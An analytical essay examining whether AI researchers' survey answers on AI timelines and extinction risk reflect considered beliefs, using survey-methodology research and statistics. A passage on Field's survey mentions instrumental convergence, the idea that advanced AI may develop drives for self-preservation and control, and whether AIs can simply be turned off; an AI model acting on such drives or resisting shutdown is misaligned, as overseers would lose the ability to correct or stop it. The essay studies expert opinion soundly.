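# Do AI researchers' survey answers reflect considered beliefs?

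## What the surveys ask and what is in dispute

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence for people who publish AI research. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will outdo people at particular tasks and at everything, and how good or bad the result will be for humanity. Journalists and policy analysts quote the median answers as what experts believe, but critics and some prominent AI researchers doubt that the medians represent experts' beliefs.

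The best-known number comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power. TIME reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such an outcome, which is roughly what a median of 5% means. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented thousands of differing answers as one shared forecast. AI Impacts also asked the same people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% called the subject a particular interest, according to its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods. The others may still have had views of their own, since the next answer down was for people who had thought enough to form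 them. Still, most of the answers behind the 5% came from people who work mainly on other questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists as a strength of expert surveys that they capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of the technology, but it also warns that different wordings produce substantially different results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If Hinton is right, the 5% is the median of thousands of gut feelings.

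Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, blames the questionnaire more than the respondents. He declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", some by telling respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. On this view, the wording itself creates the worry that appears in the answers. AI Impacts replies to a related complaint that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. That reply addresses the order of the questions for half the sample, but not Dietterich's objection to their wording.

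Grace claims less for the survey's numbers than many who quote them. In the FAQ, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. Grace also told New Scientist, in a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. A defender of the survey can therefore concede that the percentage is unreliable and still maintain that researchers believe the risk is real. Whether they held that belief before they were surveyed is a separate question and harder to settle.

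### The survey as a respondent meets it

AI Impacts emails its survey invitation to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague to avoid getting replies mainly from people worried about AI. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. Respondents can look through the first three pages before having to answer anything, and only the third of these mentions extinction.

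In 2023, AI Impacts offered respondents $50 for taking part, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. It had first run a pilot that offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and none to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer payment to everyone. Respondents received the same amount whether they worked on an answer for an hour or typed the first number that came to mind, and they earned nothing extra for being right.

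At each stage of the survey, software randomly assigns each respondent one of several questions, or one of several versions of a question, so most questions reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. This keeps the survey short while letting AI Impacts ask about more topics. It also allows split-ballot experiments, in which random subsets of respondents get different wordings of a question. Because the wordings are assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers that is larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. AI Impacts tested its questions beforehand by having people talk aloud as they answered and explain what they took each question to mean. This guards against misunderstanding, but people can understand a question and still have no answer to it.

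AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents for the first edition, 738 for the second, 2,778 for the third (2023) and 1,580 for the fourth (2024). The number rose in 2023 because AI Impacts, which had surveyed authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, added three more conferences and a journal. About 15% of the people it could reach that year took part. AI Impacts has published the 2023 edition's question wordings, a journal article and the anonymized answers. For the 2024 edition, the most recent, it sums up the researchers' picture of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

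### Questions about when

Some questions concern narrow milestones. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and building a payment-processing website from scratch, and each respondent answered questions about four of them. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

The dates that newspapers report are for two much larger milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task" better than people who work for pay, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents are to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and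 to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Each respondent is asked about only one of the two milestones.

As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the definitions look like descriptions of nearly the same event. The questions around them differ, though. Respondents asked about HLMI are told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Those asked about FAOL first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

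Each question about timing comes in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI exists to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gets the same framing throughout. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers under either framing. If you think the chance reaches 50% in 20 years, you should write "20" under the first and "50%" under the second. In practice, the fixed-years framing yields later dates.

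Either way the respondent ends up with three pairs of a year and a probability, and these sketch a probability distribution over years: a statement of how likely the milestone is to have arrived by any given date. Suppose a researcher gives 10% for 5 years from now, 50% for 20 years and 90% for 60. Plotted on a chart, the three points suggest a curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, steeply at first and then more slowly. Grace and colleagues fit such a curve to each respondent's points, using a standard family of curves known as gamma distributions. They then average the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i*'s curve gives to arrival by year *t*, the combined forecast for *n* respondents is

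*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline year is the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023 that was 2047, with 1,714 respondents' curves in the average.

The 2047 date therefore depends on both the respondents' answers and the analysts' method, and any given respondent, or even all of them, may not have had that year in mind. If half the respondents were sure of a date before 2035 and the other half were sure of a date after 2100, the average curve would reach 50% by 2035 and then stay flat until 2100, which would match no one's opinion. The individual curves also include estimates that respondents never gave directly, because each curve fills in the years between the three points a person supplied.

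A single year also doesn't show how spread out the combined forecast is. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from December 2024, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of just the middle one. His summary, which merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

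### Questions about how good or bad

The long-run value question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asks how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity will be in the long run. They divide 100% among five outcomes. AI Impacts reports these results from 2,704 respondents in 2023:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for instance a fast rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
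| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for instance human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the average, and a few very high answers can pull it up. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The means in the table add up to 100% because every respondent's five numbers do. The medians add up to only 75% because the person with the middle answer on one line is usually not the person with the middle answer on the next. The column of medians therefore doesn't represent the outlook of a typical researcher.

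Extinction appears in this question only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent could assign that outcome a 5% probability while thinking mainly of some other disaster. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median answer for that outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022.

The extinction questions, near the end of the questionnaire, are more direct. Each respondent gets one of three versions, all of which ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version gives "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit. In 2023 its median answer was 5% and its mean 16.2%. The second gives "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, also with no time limit, and had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The third repeats the first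 but adds "within the next 100 years", and had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Unlike the long-run value question, none of the three includes the assumption that HLMI will exist.

Because the question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, a respondent who thinks people will survive but permanently lose control of their future belongs in the same count as one who expects everyone to die. "A 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" is therefore a loose paraphrase, however much thought went into the 5%.

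### What would make an answer a considered belief

In this dispute, a considered belief is a view that someone held before being asked, that is based on reasons and consistent with their related views, and that doesn't change when the question is reworded or they think about it more. An answer can have only some of these properties, and no single kind of evidence tests for all of them.

It is hardest to observe whether respondents held a view before the survey. AI Impacts asks them how much they have thought about the subject, but they may overstate or understate it. The question also concerns the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has barely considered those may have thought hard about how fast the technology is moving, and so have a real forecast for HLMI but none for extinction. The distribution of answers gives indirect evidence, because people who make up a number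 on the spot tend to choose certain numbers, such as 50%.

A percentage alone doesn't show whether the respondent had reasons for it. To find out, researchers need interviews, or panels and tournaments whose members write down their arguments. But reasons given on request are weaker evidence than they seem, because an articulate person can make up a justification as quickly as a number.

Agreement with related views is easier to check, because some of it is arithmetic. Nobody can consistently give extinction within 100 years a higher probability than extinction at any time. Respondents should also expect HLMI, which concerns all tasks, at about the same time as FAOL, which concerns all occupations, unless they see a difference between the two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, headed his discussion of the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". But each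 respondent got only one version of many questions, so much of the contradiction is between similar groups who answered different wordings. We can't tell from it which individuals, if any, would have contradicted themselves.

Split-ballot experiments test whether answers stay stable when a question is reworded. They are better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. If rewording changes the answers, either something other than a settled view influenced them or the wordings meant different things to respondents. If the answers stay the same, respondents may all be guessing in the same way. Evidence on whether answers are stable under reflection comes from asking people again later, letting experts argue and then revise their answers, and paying people for accuracy so that they have a reason to think harder. A changed answer does not by itself show that a researcher's belief was unconsidered.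 ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 editions, for example, and a thoughtful researcher might well have changed a forecast because of it.

A researcher can also hold a considered belief at one level of precision and not at another. They may have good reasons, which would survive argument, for thinking that the danger from AI is real, and still have no more basis for writing 5% than 2% or 15%. Grace's remark about a non-minuscule risk fits this case, and it suggests asking separately whether the direction of an answer, its rough size and its exact figure reflect considered beliefs.

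Whether an answer was carefully considered is a separate question from whether it was accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, underestimated that progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters were wrong despite their careful forecasting habits, and a researcher who typed "20 years" without a moment's thought may turn out to be right. A long run of correct answers on many unrelated tasks would be hard to explain by luck, so outcomes are some evidence of how much respondents knew. That evidence is available only where outcomes can be checked, as they already can for some of the 39 tasks. No one will be able to check the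 5% in time for the result to be useful.

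## How people answer questions they have not thought about

An AI researcher who has never wondered when machines will outdo people at everything can still give a number in a survey. Political scientists have studied such answers since the 1960s, mostly among American voters, and they disagree about where the answers come from. Each of their theories predicts what happens when pollsters reword or repeat a question. A scientist asked about their own field is in a different position from a voter asked about foreign aid, but the predictions can be tested on either group.

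### Opinions about laws nobody has heard of

The simplest way to detect answers given without a prior view is to ask about something people are very unlikely to have a view on. Smith (1981) reviews several such studies in *Nonattitudes*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% offered an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law that did not exist, and 33% took a side.

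Many of these people had some basis for their answers. One of Schuman and Presser's questions concerned the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Some respondents inferred from the name that the act was meant to curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. Their answers reflected a real view about inflation, but not an opinion about the act itself. Similarly, a researcher who has never estimated the risk might answer 10% to the ESPAI's extinction questions out of a general unease about AI.

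Most people in both studies declined to give an opinion, and the proportion who decline depends on how easy the survey makes declining. According to Smith, offering "don't know" as an option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, interviewers asked people how liberal or conservative they were. When interviewers didn't mention "don't know" as an option, 4.7% of people gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when they did.

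### Fixed views and coin flips

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the public opinion surveys record consists of "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no view on the question beforehand. He drew on a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

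Converse rejected the explanation that the others had changed their minds, for two reasons that Smith sets out. First, the totals on each side barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to offset changes in the other almost exactly. Second, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although real changes of mind should accumulate over time.

Converse proposed instead that some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 have fixed views on a two-way question and the other 70 flip a coin each time. In the second round all 30 repeat their answer, and so do about 35 of the coin-flippers, by luck. That makes 65 in 100, or 13 in 20. In general, if *f* is the share of people with fixed views, the share who give the same answer twice is

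*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2

and therefore *f* = 2*s* − 1. A survey in which 65% of people repeat their answer looks fairly stable, but on this model fewer than half of those 65 have an opinion.

The model also predicts what happens in a third round. The 35 people who switched sides between the first two rounds must all be coin-flippers, so half of them should repeat their second answer. The 65 who stayed put are 30 people with fixed views and 35 coin-flippers who happened to give the same answer twice, so 47 or 48 of them, about 73%, should give that answer again. Converse ran this test on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He measured agreement by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The model predicted a correlation of 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and he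 found 0.004 and 0.49. His other questions fitted the model less closely, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

AI researchers might resemble politicians more than ordinary voters, since AI is their profession. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would stay on the same side of an issue after two years, which by the formula above would mean that 80% had fixed views. But as Smith points out, Converse had never asked the same politicians the questions twice. He inferred that their views were stable from how well their positions on different issues fitted together. Converse also found that people with firm views on one issue often had none on another. The same may be true of AI researchers on timing and extinction.

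### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed Converse's data. He argued that voters have stable opinions, but the questions and answer options are so vague that voters can answer differently on different days without changing their minds. After allowing for this vagueness, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency in their answers to the questions. As a sign of the questions' weakness, he noted that Converse had reworded them for members of Congress, who would have found the simpler versions hard to answer.

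Converse's three-round test cannot settle this dispute. Suppose nobody flips coins. All 100 people lean one way or the other, half in each direction, but the question is so vague that each person gives the answer they lean towards only 77% of the time. About 65% will then give the same answer in the first two rounds. In the third round, half of the switchers and about 73% of the others will repeat their second answer. The coin-flipping model produced the same figures. Any model yields this pattern if each person's chance of giving a particular answer stays constant and their answers are independent between rounds. The test is good evidence against real changes of mind, but it can't show whether a minority have firm opinions or everyone has a shaky one.

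If survey answers are unstable because people lack opinions, well-informed people should give much steadier answers than others, whereas vague questions should make everyone's answers unstable. Achen found only slight differences between groups of voters. However, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites later studies that tested people's political knowledge and found that better-informed people's answers varied less.

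Another way to check whether faulty wording makes answers unstable is to improve the questions. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within a single online survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes. In four experiments, they compared old questions from the American National Election Study with clearer versions. Two of the clearer versions produced slightly less stable answers and two produced slightly more stable ones, but chance could explain all of these differences. Achen was right that a changed answer doesn't prove that someone had no opinion, but faulty wording seems to explain less of the instability than he thought.

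Jenke and King trace much of the inconsistency in people's answers to randomness in how they decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known. Respondents then voted for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents didn't do this. So even people who know the relevant probability don't always give the same answer.

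People also changed their answers more often when the questions were harder. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer about environmental regulation. The regulation question used a seven-point scale, which also offers more ways to differ than a two-way choice. The ESPAI asks for a number of years or a percentage, which allows even more possible answers. Few respondents would give exactly the same figure twice even if their views were fairly stable, so it makes more sense to check whether the two figures are close.

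### Whatever comes to mind

Converse and Achen both assume that a person with a real opinion has a single, stable one. Zaller and Feldman instead propose that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side of an issue or the other. When an interviewer asks a question, a few of these come to mind more or less at random, though recent thoughts have a better chance. The respondent averages them and answers. Respondents who have thought a lot about the subject may draw on many considerations, while others may answer from the first that comes to mind.

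In Zaller and Feldman's data, a teacher interviewed in May strongly favored more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither answer was random or insincere. When Zaller and Feldman asked people to talk through three policy questions before answering, about three quarters showed some sign of being torn.

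On this theory, a question can influence how people answer it by bringing certain considerations to mind. In a Cold War experiment that the two authors recount, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, presumably because that question had made them think about fairness. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* argues more generally that wording effects are hard to explain if people have definite preferences, but easy to explain if one question can draw on several partly relevant attitudes.

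Earlier questions in a survey can still influence people who care about an issue. Zaller and Feldman describe work by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and said it was very important. Other people's answers did not shift. An AI researcher who is fascinated by a topic but has mixed feelings about it may be especially sensitive to earlier questions.

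Some newer evidence is hard to reconcile with the theory. If answers are unstable mostly because people's considerations shift, then asking the same lead-in question each time before a repeated test question should make their answers more consistent. Jenke and King tried this with five different lead-ins and found almost no effect. But they repeated the test question only minutes later, which gave people much less time to start thinking about something else than the month the teacher had.

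Zaller and Feldman expected that people who talked through an issue before answering would recall more considerations and so give steadier answers from one interview to the next. But their answers were no steadier than those of a comparison group, and the less informed among them were less steady. The comparison wasn't clean, because the survey gave only the comparison group an explicit chance to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many people without views from that group. Still, thinking about an issue for an extra minute evidently doesn't give people a settled opinion on it.

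### Settling for a passable answer

Answering a hard question well means working out what it asks, searching one's memory, weighing what turns up and choosing a response. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick argues that when this is too much work, some people settle for an answer that seems acceptable, which he calls satisficing. They may cut the memory search short or, in the stronger form of satisficing, skip it. They may pick the first option that sounds reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give a list of different items the same rating. Someone asked for a percentage might write 50% or repeat the number from the previous question.

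People answered Jenke and King's two-way question much more consistently when they spent a few more seconds on it. Among those who spent about two seconds, half changed their answer when asked again, as they would if they were answering at random. The proportion fell quickly as people took longer, and levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. To check that time itself made the difference, Jenke and King gave people randomly chosen time limits. About half of those with two seconds changed their answer, compared with 26% of those with six.

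ESPAI respondents have some reason to satisfice, or settle for a good enough answer, since the questions are difficult and they are paid the same for any answer. But speed alone wouldn't show who is satisficing, because a researcher who already has a forecast can also answer quickly.

### Building an estimate during the question

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four stages. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use these to form a judgment, and then fit the judgment to the available answers. Only the beliefs and feelings have to exist before the question is asked, so respondents can form the judgment on the spot.

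Many psychologists who study judgment think that people seldom have probabilities stored in memory and instead work them out when asked. For example, a structural engineer who is asked how likely it is that a particular bridge will need major repairs within ten years may never have thought about that bridge. The engineer might ask about its age, material and traffic, then say 30%. The answer might have been 20% or 40% on another day, but it still draws on years of experience and is worth more than a passer-by's guess.

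Such an answer falls between a considered belief and the random answers Converse described. AI researchers may give this kind of answer if asked when machines will do every task better than people, because they know how fast systems have improved and where they still fail. They have much less relevant experience to draw on when asked about extinction.

### When averaging removes the noise

If individual answers are noisy, an average over hundreds of people might still be reliable. Suppose that each answer *x*ᵢ is the sum of three parts:

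*x*ᵢ = *v* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

Here *v* is the value we want to know, *b* is an error that everyone shares, and *e*ᵢ is respondent *i*'s own error, which averages zero over many people. Averaging the answers shrinks only the individual errors. If these errors are independent and typically about 20 percentage points, the average of 1,000 answers will typically miss *v* + *b* by about 0.6 points (20 divided by the square root of 1,000).

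Independence matters a great deal. Researchers read the same news and talk to the same colleagues, so their errors may lean the same way. If *σ* is the typical size of an individual error and *ρ* the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With a standard deviation (*σ*) of 20 points, a correlation of 0.1 between respondents' errors raises the standard error of the average for 1,000 people from 0.6 points to 6.4. Surveying a million more people would barely reduce it.

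A larger sample does not reduce the shared error *b*. If a question's wording makes everyone think of disasters, or a mood runs through the whole profession, surveying more people only measures the effect of that wording or mood more precisely.

Even independent errors don't cancel out near the ends of a scale. Someone whose considered estimate is 1% can err downwards by at most one point but upwards by as much as 99. Suppose that 30% of respondents have thought about extinction and answer 1%, while the other 70% pick a number from 0 to 100 uniformly at random. The mean will be about 35% and the median about 29%, however many people take part. The median in the 2023 ESPAI was 5%, which rules out that much random guessing unless the guessers preferred low numbers.

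### Four ways to read an answer

An answer to an ESPAI question could be a settled forecast, an estimate made on the spot, an expression of a general attitude towards AI, or noise. The table shows what to expect from each kind, assuming that the reworded question means the same as the original and that no important news arrives between surveys.

| Reading | If the question is reworded | If the same person answers again | If the person argues and reflects | When the outcome is known |
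|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled forecast | Hardly changes | Nearly the same answer | Changes only for a new argument or fact | As accurate as the reasons behind it |
| Estimate built on the spot | Shifts, because different knowledge comes to mind | Varies around a stable middle | Often moves as the person recalls or learns more | Better than chance where the person knows the subject |
| Expression of attitude | Follows the tone of the question and largely ignores details such as a time limit | Equally hopeful or worried, though the number may differ | Moves little unless the person's feelings about AI change | Little connection with accuracy |
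| Noise | Content makes no difference, but the choice of answers on offer can | Unrelated to the first answer, though the group's results look the same | A new answer unrelated to the old one | No better than chance |

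## How much respondents say they have thought about the questions

The simplest way to find out whether researchers had a view before the survey is to ask them. AI Impacts asks how much they have previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and offers five answers, each with an example.

| Answer | Example shown to respondents |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
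| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

In 2023, 10.3% of respondents answered "a great deal". Grace and colleagues also report that 621 people answered "very little" or "a little", and 1,113 answered "a lot" or "a great deal". If all 2,704 people who answered the long-run value question also answered this one, about 23% chose one of the two lowest answers, 36% "a moderate amount", 31% "a lot" and 10% "a great deal".

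Roughly 59% therefore chose an answer below the one for people with views of their own. If their answers are taken literally, most of the estimates behind the 5% median came from people who didn't claim to have a view. That reading may be too strict, because a researcher with a firm opinion could still tick "a moderate amount" if colleagues talk about the subject almost constantly. Others may have ticked "a lot" because it is awkward for an AI researcher to admit ignoring the subject.

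A separate question was about how much thought respondents had given to when HLMI would arrive. Only 7.6% answered "a great deal", although timing is probably closer to their daily work than social impacts are.

### Nearly everyone answered anyway

People who had thought little about the subject still gave numbers. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the extinction questions, so at least three quarters of the 23% who reported little thought must have answered it too. Across the survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions. People most often skipped the question about how many years it would take until machines could replace AI researchers, which 90.3% answered. Respondents know that occupation best, so skipping a question doesn't seem to be a good sign of ignorance.

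A high response rate would be more reassuring if people without a view had an easy way to say so. Grace and colleagues list the answers they discarded from each part of the survey. The list includes "I don't understand" for questions about worrying scenarios and the traits of future AI systems. It includes no "don't know" for questions about timing or extinction, which suggests that the survey didn't offer that option there. Respondents could leave those questions blank, but they couldn't skip the long-run value question.

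In the general-population surveys that Smith reviewed, many more people said "don't know" when interviewers offered it as an option. AI researchers might choose that option less often, but if it isn't offered, we would expect a 96% response rate whether or not they had views.

About 7% of respondents also gave at least one impossible timing answer, in which the probability that machines would have reached a milestone was lower for a later year than for an earlier one. These respondents evidently didn't check their answers, though they may have thought carefully about the topic and misread the question.

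Listening to people as they answer could show more directly whether they recall a forecast or build one on the spot. AI Impacts' think-aloud interviews with AI researchers and students might have done this, but Grace and colleagues only report findings about how people interpreted the questions. For example, they suspect that some people thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines, although the definition rules out that reading.

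### Answers from people who had thought more and less

If careful thought changes researchers' answers, those who have thought more about the questions should answer differently from those who have thought less. The table compares the 2023 medians of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" with those of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little". The first row combines the three extinction questions, and the others come from the long-run value question.

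| Outcome | Had thought more | Had thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similar disempowerment | 9% | 5% |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 30% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The groups gave similar answers. The four-point gap on extinction is small compared with the disagreement among individuals. On the most widely asked version of the question, the middle half of all answers spanned 19 points. The people who had thought less were clearly not picking numbers at random between 0 and 100, because their median would then have been near 50%.

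Another table in the same appendix shows a much larger difference. In it, 71% of those who had thought more gave a probability above 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But the median for the first group was 5%, so at least half of its members gave 5% or less, and the 71% and the 5% can't both be right. The contradiction appears in both the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version.

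The 71% also conflicts with the result for the whole sample. Among all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the table's percentages are right, about 1,000 of them are in the two groups it covers (34% of 621 plus 71% of 1,113). That leaves about 30 among the 970 or so people who had thought a moderate amount, or 3%. It would be very strange if they were so much less worried than both the people who had thought less and those who had thought more.

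The most likely explanation is that two figures in the table were swapped. For people who had thought more, the table lists the share giving a chance "greater than 10%" as 41% for extremely good outcomes and 71% for extremely bad ones. Swapping these figures makes them fit the group's medians of 15% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. It also puts the middle group's 37% for extremely bad outcomes between the 34% for people who had thought less and the 41% for people who had thought more. The table's "greater than 10%" must also mean "at least 10%", since it lists 68% for extremely good outcomes among people who had thought less, and at most half of them can have given more than their median of 10%.

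The swap is an inference that the anonymized answers could confirm or refute, but the 71% is wrong if the medians are right. The group sizes come from the same table, so they also call for some caution.

### Does thinking raise the estimate?

With the swap, people who had thought more about the subject were somewhat more likely to see a substantial risk. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking may have changed people's estimates, perhaps because the arguments for danger were stronger than they expected, or that people who were already worried may have thought about the subject more.

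The ESPAI cannot separate these explanations because it records a person's estimate and how much they have thought about the subject at the same time. Suppose one researcher started at 2%, read about the subject for a month and ended at 10%. Another started with a hunch of 10%, read for a month because of it and still ended at 10%. Both would report a lot of thought and an estimate of 10%.

A researcher who considered the danger years ago, judged it negligible and moved on might now say they had thought about it "a little". The group that reported more thought would then exclude some people who had become less worried by thinking about it.

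The people who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes, so worry alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Perhaps people who expect AI to matter a great deal, for better or worse, find it more interesting to think about. Thinking about it may also persuade people that AI could turn out either very well or very badly.

### Knowing the terms of the debate

People can mean different things by "a lot of thought". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more specifically how well AI experts knew particular ideas from AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with each idea on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

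| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
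| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had even heard of instrumental convergence.

These results suggest that most AI researchers have not studied the literature on catastrophic risk, but they may still have thought about the ideas in it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who train models do some version of this. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most didn't know the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence". Some of those who agreed may have worked out the idea themselves, and others may just have found the statement plausible when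 they read it.

Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a safety fellowship. They were the most familiar with the terms and by far the most concerned, so they may have produced much of the correlation. As with the ESPAI, concern may also have led people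 to read the literature.

Field also ran a small experiment to test whether information changes minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. The passage was randomly assigned and was either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the change. Random assignment avoids the problem of worried people choosing to read more. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the experiment can't show what months of thought would do. Interviews that took researchers through the arguments at greater length are a better test.

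### Are worried researchers behind the 5%?

When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. In that case, the 5% figure would reflect who chose to respond.

Grace's reply, in AI Impacts' FAQ, relies on the respondents who had thought least about the subject. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they felt strongly about it. The median extinction estimate among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the headline figure stays the same without the more engaged respondents, including any activists.

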